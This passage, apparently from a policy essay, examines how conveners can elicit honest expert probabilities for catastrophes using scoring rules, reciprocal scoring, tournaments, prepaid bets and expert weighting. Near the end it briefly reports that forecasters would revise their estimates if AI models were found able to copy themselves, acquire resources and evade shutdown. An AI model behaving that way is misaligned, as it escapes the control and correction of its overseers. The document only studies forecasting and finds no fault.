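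A convener who knows v can correct for it by multiplying the amounts due after a catastrophe by 1/v. If v is 0.5, for example, doubling them makes honesty optimal again. No multiplier works when v is zero, so before convening a panel it helps to check whether the question is about extinction or about an event that people and institutions would survive.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Strict propriety also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) states this explicitly in its definition. Meteorologists can't cause rain by predicting it, but a warning may lead a regulator to take precautions.

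Suppose E is the only expert above the 4% threshold, the regulator uses maxmin, and the precaution would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. If E reports 10%, the regulator acts, the risk falls to 1%, and E's expected Brier penalty is 0.018. If E reports 1%, the regulator does nothing, the risk stays at 10%, and the expected penalty is about 0.098. E's best report is just over 4%, which still triggers the precaution and has an expected penalty of about 0.011. The scoring rule therefore gives E a reason to understate the risk by more than half, even though E has no stake beyond the score.

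The convener could instead ask for the probability of the catastrophe if the regulator does nothing, and score the answer only if the regulator does nothing. But an expert whose exaggeration persuades the regulator to act would then escape any penalty. If E reports 90% and the regulator takes the precaution, nobody will find out what would have happened without it, so E's report can't be scored. An expert whose low report leads to inaction is still scored in full.

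Boutilier cites work by Othman and Sandholm and by Chen and Kash on how to score forecasts when the decision determines which outcome people can observe. In principle, a regulator could keep experts honest by ignoring 1% of warnings at random and multiplying the scoring penalty by 100 in those cases. But few regulators could defend leaving the public exposed to a serious risk just to check a forecast.

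### What a century without a catastrophe can show

Even if nobody has an outside stake and payment is certain, outcomes provide little evidence about who is right. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) if the first expert is right and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the second is. After such a century, an observer who began by giving the two estimates equal weight would put only about 71% on the lower one, which is odds of about 2.5 to 1. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 10 to 1.

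The difference in Brier scores is also tiny. If the event never happens during the century, the first expert accumulates a penalty of 0.0001 and the second 0.01, out of a possible 100. If it happens once, the second expert's total is slightly better, at 0.990 against 0.998.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect in annual forecasts. If an expert believes the risk is 1% a year but reports 10%, about 24 years without a catastrophe would favour the 1% forecast over the 10% forecast by 10 to 1. But many catastrophe panels answer a single question about a long period, which gives at most one outcome to score.

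Questions with less extreme probabilities are much more informative. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that a government will fall this year and another gives 60%. If it falls, the result favours the second forecaster by 2 to 1. If it survives, the result favours the first by 1.75 to 1. Two such results in the same direction are stronger evidence about the forecasters than the century without a catastrophe.

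### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Forecasting tournaments rely on questions of this kind, but it is controversial whether their results are informative about catastrophes. Philip Tetlock's superforecasting programme identified and trained unusually accurate forecasters in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In 2022, Nassim Taleb, known for his work on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors called the programme a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers quote the charge and reply to it in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

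According to the reply, Taleb and his co-authors accused the programme of using sports-like tournaments to build survival functions, which give the probability that an event will exceed each possible size. They thought extreme value theory, the statistics of very large events, was more rigorous. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and never to build survival functions. The question writers chose events they considered 10% to 90% likely.

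On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This is good evidence of skill on questions with moderate probabilities. But A to E disagree about whether a risk is 0.1% or 10%, so almost all of their dispute concerns probabilities that the tournaments did not test.

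Tetlock and colleagues concede most of this. They see statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody has tested whether their selection and training can produce teams that cope with extreme risks. They acknowledge that it might take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated about such risks, and that even then there would be only one run of history to judge by.

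They describe two main objections from Taleb's side. The first is that a 10% improvement in forecasts of next year's temperature would be worthless if the forecasters missed a 0.01% chance of a sudden 3°C rise. The second is that measures of accuracy that work for ordinary events become unstable when rare extremes dominate the total harm.

Tetlock and colleagues' own main objection is that anyone who decides which threats deserve an alarm is already judging probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, but recognising a frivolous claim requires some idea of how likely it is. Without a way to filter such claims, Tetlock and colleagues argue, anyone who can tell a frightening enough story about a technology gains "de facto veto power" over it. Under maxmin, a single expert who reports a high probability is in the same position.

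Hypothetical curves based on the accuracy of tournament forecasters illustrate the trade-off between catching real threats and raising false alarms. If superforecasters set their threshold to catch 50% of real threats, they also raise alarms for 16% of harmless ones. To catch 99%, they must raise alarms for 90% of harmless ones. For ordinary forecasters, the corresponding false-alarm rates are 31% and 96%. If only one candidate threat in 100 were real, even superforecasters using the stricter 50% setting would raise about 32 false alarms for every correct one. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that skill on ordinary questions carries over fully to rare ones.

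Taleb and his co-authors are right that a good tournament score doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. But that doesn't mean a regulator can do without probabilities, and under Taleb's alternative someone still has to judge which worst cases are credible.

A tournament record may still help if the questions concern early signs of a catastrophe, such as small naval clashes that might precede a war. A convener can score forecasts of such signs within months. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether a president would have been more likely to act on a warning in late 2019 that the risk of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10% if the officials giving it had a good forecasting record. But the score rewards honesty only about the signs, so an advocate could forecast them accurately and still exaggerate the probability of the catastrophe itself.

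### Experts who report an interval

All of this assumes each expert has a single credence. An expert on a poorly understood risk may instead find every probability from 0.1% to 10% reasonable. The Brier score evaluates a single probability, so the expert has to choose one.

Schervish and colleagues work out what experts will report under different decision rules. Under maxmin and the Brier score, the expert reports the number in their interval closest to 50%. For a rare event this is the top of the interval, because the expected penalty for any report below 50% is greatest at the highest probability. The expert with an interval of 0.1% to 10% therefore reports 10%, even with no bias or outside stake. If every panel member did this, the panel's range would start at the lowest of their upper limits and omit the low probabilities they also considered reasonable.

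Levi proposed another rule, under which an option is acceptable if it is best under at least one probability in the set. An expert who follows that rule could report any number in the interval. If an expert reports 10%, the convener can't tell whether the expert is sure of 10%, is reporting the top of a wide interval, or has chosen 10% for some other reason.

Scoring an expert's whole interval can reward vagueness or false precision, depending on the rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues try a generous version of the Brier score, which uses the upper end of the interval if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. Everyone can then avoid any penalty by reporting 0 to 100%. If the convener adds a penalty equal to the width of the interval, an expert whose true interval is 25% to 75% receives a total penalty of 9/16 for reporting it, but only 1/4 for reporting exactly 50%, whether or not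 the event happens.

No continuous scoring rule that gives a single number as its score can make an honest interval the uniquely best report. This is because any report leads to one of two penalties, depending on whether the event happens. Suppose the rule already makes honesty best for experts with exact credences. If an interval's expected penalty at some exact credence is lower than that of every exact report, an expert with that credence will report the interval instead. Otherwise, some exact report does at least as well as the interval whether or not the event happens, so an expert whose credence is that interval has no reason to report it.

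In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce. Joyce wants to judge the rationality of credences by their accuracy and also to represent them by sets of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he can't do both.

A convener can elicit one end of the interval at a time. For a maxmin expert, Seidenfeld and colleagues add 1 to the Brier penalty if the event doesn't happen. The expert's worst case is then the lowest probability in the interval, so the best report is the lower end. Adding 1 only if the event does happen elicits the upper end. But if the convener adds the two scores together, an expert whose interval is 0 to 100% gets a total penalty of 2 for reporting it and only 1.5 for reporting exactly 50%.

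Seidenfeld and colleagues use the second score only to break ties on the first, so that both reports stay honest. This is mathematically sound but hard to turn into a payment, because an expert who is paid for both scores will accept a slightly worse result on the first for a much better one on the second.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the problem to the expert's indecision, since an expert with a set of probabilities can't always tell which report has the better expected score. One report may be better under some of the probabilities and worse under others. Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker tell the expert how it will combine the set, for example by averaging or by maxmin, and pay the expert a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's gains. The expert can then use the same rule to compare reports.

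An expert who knows the exact rule gains nothing by lying, but other reports may do as well as the honest one. Under maxmin with a fixed-cost precaution, an expert whose interval is 0.1% to 10% can report 5% to 10% and receive the same payment, because the regulator makes the same decision. The lower end doesn't affect that decision, so the expert has no incentive to report it accurately.

Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only how likely it is to use each of several rules, and pick one after the expert has reported. Suppose the regulator will set the scale of a programme at a fraction α of the way up the reported interval, and will draw α at random between 0 and 1. An expert who misreported either end of the interval would be worse off for nearly every α, so only the true interval is best on average. This method requires a choice as fine-grained as the scale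 of a programme, because quite different intervals would often lead to the same yes-or-no decision.

The method still requires an outcome to score, so it doesn't work for extinction. The expert must also know something about how the regulator will use the interval, which is the same information advocates need to work out which end to move. Random selection makes a lie less certain to succeed, but an advocate for precaution would still gain on average by raising either end, unless their share of the regulator's gains outweighed their stake in a larger programme. Reciprocal scoring and prepaid bets at least don't require waiting for the catastrophe.

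## Choose an incentive that does not wait for the catastrophe

When a convener cannot score experts against the outcome in time, it can score them against something it will know sooner, such as other experts' forecasts or the answers to near-term questions. It can also ask them to back their opinions with loans. A good substitute should penalize lying by an advocate like B, who believes 0.5% but reports 5% to get the precaution, and still let a sincere outlier like E, who believes 10% when the panel's median is 2%, report that belief.

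### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecasts instead of the event. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* that an organiser recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows, so the organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered.

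If the other group is skilled and works hard, a forecaster's best guide to its answer should be the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million and careful modelling gives 500 million. The forecasters win only if they all agree, so any of the three answers can be an equilibrium. But if Anna always works hard, Bob and Charlie know that someone does, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer, then only the careful answer is stable.

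The assumption about hard work doesn't hold on a divided panel. A and E may both have worked hard and still reached 0.1% and 10%.

Karger and colleagues also give a formal model, in which a forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to the other forecasts. If p is the forecaster's own credence, m is the figure they expect from the others, and the prize matters w times as much to them as the truth, the best report is

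r = (p + wm)/(1 + w).

In the model, each forecaster's only information is an unbiased signal about the truth, so each expects the others to agree with them on average. Then m equals p, and the best report is p. When m and p differ, the best report lies between them.

The method works even for questions about policies, including what would have happened without a precaution that the regulator took, because another group's forecast is available whether or not the policy was adopted. Such questions need careful wording. A forecaster might predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. Karger and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

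### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that would soon have answers. Their final sample of 1,284 people from an online survey platform predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. Each person gave a median and four other percentiles. Everyone received $5, and each group had five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and in a control group they went to people chosen at random.

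| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Reward for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The two rewarded groups were statistically indistinguishable on median forecasts, and both beat the control group. The group rewarded for matching outcomes did slightly better on the full set of percentiles.

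This is good evidence that a prize for matching a skilled panel can improve forecasts about as much as a prize for matching the actual outcomes. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the participants had no stake in the answers and each question came with a link to historical data. The superforecasters also had a reason to be accurate, since they were competing for prizes based on the outcomes. On a question about extinction, the organiser could reward both groups only for agreeing with each other.

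The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams did not communicate, and each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings).

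But the forecasters could agree and still be wrong. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Later research supported some of their policy rankings, such as their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked first among single policies, though Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

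Afterwards, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Although the group had been chosen for its commitment to accuracy, seven said they had sometimes deviated from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. The other twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The most common reason for deviating, which seven people selected, was that their own team's median seemed a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

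### How paying for agreement narrows the range

Suppose A to E each expect the other group's median to be 2%. The table applies the formula to their reports.

| Expert | Credence | Report if truth and prize matter equally | Report if the prize matters nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.05% | 1.81% |
| B | 0.5% | 1.25% | 1.85% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| D | 5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| E | 10% | 6% | 2.8% |

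If the other group is similar, its median is 2%, so the experts have predicted it correctly and have no reason to change their reports. But with the larger prize, the range has shrunk from 0.1–10% to 1.8–2.8%, even though none of the experts has learned anything or changed their mind. A maxmin regulator with a 4% threshold would have taken the precaution based on the honest reports, but now does not.

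Karger and colleagues discuss a similar problem with private information. A forecaster who has read an obscure article may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. They recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, compared with 59% for a panel of five. Larger teams do not help E, though, if E has the same information as everyone else and interprets it differently.

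Reciprocal scoring does not do much to restrain B either. Suppose B cares only about money, gains b for each unit by which the reported probability rises, and pays k times the squared distance from the other group's median. B's best report is

r = m + b/(2k).

This is the earlier formula for a Brier penalty that B is certain to pay, with the expected median m in place of B's credence. With k at $10,000 and b at $2,000, B would report 12%, and so would any other expert with the same stake and the same m, so the convener would learn nothing about their credences. If B only needed to report just over 4% to get the precaution, that report would cost B $4 more than reporting the expected 2%. The only improvement is that B would have to pay immediately.

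The convener could instead ask each expert for their own credence but pay only for a separate prediction of what others will say. E could then report 10% and still win the prize by predicting that the median will be 2%. But B could also report 5% without lowering B's chance of winning.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the others specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of people like themselves, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had written.

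Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the incentives in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A prize for a forecast about 2100 would have motivated nobody, so participants received no reward for their own probabilities on long-run questions. On those questions, they earned money for predicting what superforecasters and specialists would say. The institute also offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

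The next table gives the medians for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
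| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The participants last updated these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On AI and nuclear war, the specialists' probabilities of extinction were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. But the two groups agreed almost exactly about natural causes, for which there is a geological and astronomical record. Karger takes this as a sign that the specialists were not simply giving higher numbers for everything.

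The groups also had months to persuade each other, but neither materially changed the other's views, according to the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The article suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

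Poor engagement might also explain why the estimates moved so little. Some participants recall slow replies, hasty notes and anonymous teammates in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. But the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, with average estimates of about 25% in the worried group and 0.1% in the sceptical group. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. Karger believes they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. A wide range can therefore persist after long discussion, even if no one is lying.

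Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. A summary by Hadshar with the institute compares the top fifth of these predictors in each group with the whole group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median among superforecasters was 0.088% for the top fifth and 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI specialists, it was 0.24% for the top fifth and 3% for the whole group. A convener who trusted people with high reciprocal scores would therefore lower the panel's estimate considerably.

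That would be hard to justify on this evidence. The top fifth of the AI specialists was only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall because they predicted other superforecasters better, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the specialists about equally well.

In principle, E could put the risk at 10% and correctly predict that most others put it much lower. But according to the journal article, strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Some sincere outliers may therefore score badly because they misjudge how unusual their views are, which doesn't show that they have misjudged the risk.

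A convener might reduce this problem by rewarding experts separately for predicting each school of thought's views. Karger, Monrad and colleagues report that Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each would say. Scoring experts this way rewards them for understanding opposing views and does not penalise them for disagreeing.

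### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward people for answers that are more common than the group expected, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share/predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

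Suppose a large panel must say whether a risk is above 4%. The experts all initially think the evidence is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If it is alarming, half of them will honestly answer yes, and if it is reassuring, a tenth will. Each expert sees part of the evidence and treats their own conclusion as a clue about everyone else's.

An expert who believes the answer is yes puts the probability of alarming evidence at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, and predicts that 43% of the panel will say yes. An expert who believes the answer is no puts that probability at about 36% and predicts that 24% will say yes. If everyone else is honest, the scores are as follows.

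| Answer | Score if evidence is alarming | Score if evidence is reassuring | Expected by someone who believes yes | Expected by someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.43 | −0.95 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| No | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

Both kinds of expert expect to do best by being honest. With this method, a minority answer scores well if it is more common than the panel predicted, so a sincere outlier can do better than under reciprocal scoring.

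Lying also carries a fairly large penalty in this example. B believes the answer is no, and saying yes would lower B's expected score by about 0.49. If B stood to gain $1 million from the precaution, the convener would have to pay about $2.1 million per unit of score to deter the lie. That is a lot of money, but far less than the Brier penalty of about $816 million needed in the earlier example.

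However, these results depend on demanding conditions. The experts must start with the same expectations about how opinions will vary with the evidence, and those who reach the same conclusion must make the same predictions about others. The panel must be large enough that one answer hardly affects the shares. On a panel of five, B's own yes adds 20 percentage points to the share that says yes, which helps make that answer surprisingly common. Honesty is only an equilibrium, so it may stop being the best choice if others lie. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a study by Frank and others in which the method improved honesty in online surveys, but survey respondents usually have less at stake than members of a policy panel.

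The condition about shared expectations is the most doubtful for a panel on catastrophes. E may think the others have misread evidence that everyone has seen. E's own opinion is then no evidence of how many others will agree. If E expects the actual shares to equal the predicted ones, both answers have an expected score of zero, and E has no financial reason to be honest.

### Weighting experts by their performance

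A convener can also score experts on questions whose answers can be checked, and use the scores to decide whose opinion of the catastrophe to trust. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity, so the true value should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th about one time in ten.

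Cooke's calibration score measures how plausible an expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. Suppose an expert's intervals miss the true value on five questions out of ten. A well-calibrated expert would miss that many about once in 600 tests, so this expert's score is very low. A second score rewards narrow intervals, since anyone could avoid misses by making their intervals enormous. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in an average, and experts whose calibration is below a cutoff can receive no weight.

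The range ignores weights, so a convener who uses it can apply only the cutoff. In practice the method becomes an entrance exam.

E can pass the exam and still report 10%, so the exam treats sincere outliers better than paying for agreement does. But B could also pass by answering every test question honestly, then exaggerate the probability of catastrophe. The exam measures skill and gives B no reason to be honest about a question it doesn't include.

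So far, skill on near-term questions has not shown whose view of the long-term risk is more accurate. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares accuracy on these with beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists were also about equally accurate overall.

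But the two groups made different mistakes. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. On three other AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%. On climate technology, the specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

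Testing people only on AI benchmarks would therefore have favoured the specialists, and testing them only on green hydrogen would have favoured the superforecasters. An advocate who helped choose the test questions could influence the range without misreporting any probabilities.

The lack of a correlation is not strong evidence that near-term skill is irrelevant. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. More questions will have answers in 2030. For now, the results give a convener no reason to exclude either the worried or the unworried from a panel based on near-term accuracy.

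The later group of 22 did not find near-term questions that would settle their dispute about AI either. They estimated how much they would change their minds if various events happened by 2030, and they expected even the most informative question to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030.

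### Prepaid bets

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct. In a prepaid bet, the doubter pays the believer now, and the believer repays the money with interest if the world survives.

Suppose A pays E an amount X today, and E promises to repay R after T years unless there has been a catastrophe. Let i be the annual interest rate at which both value future money. If E's credence is p, the repayment has an expected present cost of

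(1 − p)R/(1 + i)ᵀ.

E should accept if this is less than X. The credence at which E would be indifferent, which is the probability implied by the bet, is

p = 1 − X(1 + i)ᵀ/R.

For example, let X be $1,000, T ten years and i 5%. A safe loan would then repay about $1,629. At a credence of 10%, E would agree to repay up to $1,810, while A, at 0.1%, would want at least $1,631. If they settle on $1,700, the implied probability is 4.2%. E then expects to gain about $61 in present value, and A about $43. Because both expect to gain from acting on their disagreement, E has no reason to move towards the median.

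The implied probability is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same bet would imply a probability of 12.9%. At 6%, the result would be negative, meaning E would gladly take the money even with no fear of a catastrophe. One percentage point of interest over ten years makes almost as much difference as the gap between A and E. The bet may therefore make experts look more or less worried than they are, depending on how much they need cash.

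The risk of default also distorts the price. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that E won't repay even if the world survives, A should refuse $1,700, however safe A thinks the world is. At a 10% chance of default, A would want at least $1,812. E would pay no more than $1,810, so they could not agree on a bet. A could demand security for the loan, but if E had to lock up $1,000 now, E would lose the benefit of having the money early.

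Refusing the bet is also weak evidence that an expert doesn't believe their own forecast, because a bank may offer them better terms. If a bank will lend to E at 5%, E can borrow $1,000 and repay $1,629 in ten years, instead of repaying $1,700 to A. E might then refuse the bet despite believing the 10% forecast.

One bet shows at most whether an expert's probability is above or below the one the bet implies. To get a figure, the convener could ask E for the highest repayment they would agree to, then draw a repayment at random. If the draw is no higher than E's limit, the loan goes ahead with that repayment. E's answer affects whether the loan goes ahead but not the size of the repayment, so E does best to state their true limit, $1,810. The convener can then calculate E's credence if it knows the interest rate E uses to value future money.

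B could use the same bet to make a false warning look sincere. With a credence of 0.5%, B would lose about $38 in present value by borrowing $1,000 and promising to repay $1,700. If the precaution were worth $1 million to B, the convener would have to make B borrow about $26 million on these terms to deter the lie. Few experts could credibly promise to repay that much. An advocate for inaction could likewise make a false low report look sincere by lending. The engineer who believes 6% but reports 0.01% would lose only about $19 for every $1,000 lent on these terms.

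Prepaid bets can also penalise an expert whose warning works. Suppose E borrows $1,000 and this persuades the regulator to take a precaution that reduces the risk from 10% to 1%. E is then more likely to have to repay, so the expected gain of $61 becomes an expected loss of about $33.

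## Tell an exaggerated report from a sincere extreme one

None of these payments reliably deters an advocate like B, so a convener who receives a report of 5% or 10% may need other evidence of whether the expert believes it. Even if every expert on the panel is honest, the range can be wide because of how the convener chose them.

For example, suppose 2% of the qualified people in a field sincerely put a risk at 10% or more. A panel of five chosen at random would include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and a panel of 50 about 64% of the time. If a campaign group can nominate a member, it can guarantee that one is included. Someone looking for liars on that panel would find none, even though the group had raised the upper end of the range as effectively as a false report would have.

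### How climate assessments treated an extreme outcome

Field evidence of exaggeration is hard to get because nobody can observe an expert's credence. Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, instead studied how much official and campaigning documents said about one unlikely disaster, the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 1978 the glaciologist J.H. Mercer argued that global warming could destroy the floating ice shelves that hold the sheet back. The sheet might then collapse quickly and raise sea levels by about five metres. Later research mostly made this look less likely, and in 1997 Charles Bentley put the chance of a rapid collapse in the next century or two at about 0.1%.

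Patt's theory starts from people's tendency to either ignore or inflate small probabilities. Those who write assessments know about this tendency, and how they respond depends on their purpose. The theory predicts that volunteer experts who seek agreement, as on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, will avoid discussing unlikely events, because they would struggle to agree on how to present them and the discussion could make the whole report controversial. Paid advisers writing for the organisation that hired them will explain such events fully, or leave them out if they are outside their brief. Advocates writing to influence outsiders will mention them briefly, in whatever way suits their case.

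Patt classified 38 assessments from 1981 to 1997 by purpose and by how they treated the collapse. A "detailed" treatment gave a balanced account of the science and the likelihood of collapse.

| Purpose | Assessments | No mention | Limited | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Advice | 17 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Advocacy | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

He then ran regressions that controlled for each document's year and length. In the simplest one, advisory assessments were 37 percentage points more likely than agreement assessments to mention the collapse, and advocacy assessments were 59 points more likely. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 7 to 69 points and 19 to 93 points, but neither includes zero. Models better suited to yes-or-no outcomes gave results in the same direction, though the advocacy result was significant only at the 10% level.

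Timing could explain part of the pattern. All three agreement assessments from before 1987 mentioned the collapse, but only two of the 11 later ones did, perhaps because scientists increasingly doubted Mercer's theory. Yet five of the nine advisory assessments and four of the six advocacy ones from those later years still mentioned it. A more serious weakness is that Patt judged both the purpose of each document and how fully it treated the collapse. With so few documents, a handful of different judgments could change the result.

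The study supports the idea that people treat extreme outcomes strategically, but Patt didn't observe what the authors believed, so it isn't evidence that anyone stated a false probability. For someone using a range, omissions from consensus assessments matter as much as advocates' selective emphasis. If a consensus panel leaves out a possibility because its members can't agree on how to describe it, its published range will be too narrow, even though nobody has lied.

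Patt expected opponents of climate policy to bring up the collapse too, to make the dangers of warming seem remote and speculative. His sample hardly tests this. The George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank sceptical of global warming, didn't mention the collapse in its 1996 assessment.

The evidence of understatement by the tobacco industry is much better. In 2006 a US federal court found that the major American cigarette companies had known for decades that smoking causes disease, publicly denied or minimised this, and funded research to keep the question looking open. The court could compare the companies' public statements with their internal documents. But the ruling doesn't show that every scientist who took the companies' money was lying, because an industry can also look for scientists who already doubt that its product is dangerous.

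### What people do when the experimenter knows the truth

In a laboratory, researchers know what each participant knows, so they can measure exaggeration directly. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, recruited 249 students for a game with two advisers and a decision-maker. A computer picked a random point on each of two circles. Each adviser saw both points and recommended one point per circle. The decision-maker saw only the recommendations and chose the final points. Everyone earned more the closer the final points were to their own targets. The decision-maker's targets were the computer's points, but the advisers' targets were some distance away, and everyone knew how far and in which direction.

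In the simplest version, each adviser had a bias of 60 degrees on one circle and none on the other. On average, they shifted their recommendations by 48 and 50 degrees on the circles where they were biased, and by less than one degree on the others. In another version, the advisers had opposite biases of 45 degrees on one circle and shifted their recommendations on it by 61 and 62 degrees. These shifts were larger than their biases, which resembles the counter-exaggeration in Rausser and colleagues' model. But when the opposite biases were 30 and 50 degrees, the average shifts were 29 and 50 degrees, so the pattern did not appear.

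The decision-makers allowed for bias, but they treated each circle as a separate problem. This hurt their results in the version with biases of 45 degrees, where the advisers were biased in opposite directions on the first circle and in the same direction on the second. Suppose one adviser exaggerates by 40 degrees on both circles and the other by 60. The midpoint of their recommendations is then 10 degrees off on the first circle. On the second, their recommendations are 20 degrees apart, which shows who exaggerated more, and half of that gap is the correction needed on the first circle. On a scale where 0% means learning nothing and 100% means always finding the true points, the decision-makers scored 40% in this version and 77% in the simplest one. A convener who compares an expert's answers to related questions may therefore notice exaggeration that people miss when they read each answer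 separately.

Some people don't exaggerate even when they would gain from it. Vespa and Wilson note that in experiments with a single adviser, people tell the truth more often than theory predicts. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found something similar among people who were paid for seeming well informed. A ball with an outer shell and a core came from one of two urns. In one urn the colours of shell and core always matched, and in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Each reporter chose a plan for reporting the shell's colour to an evaluator, who then saw the core's colour and estimated the chance that the ball came from the matching urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

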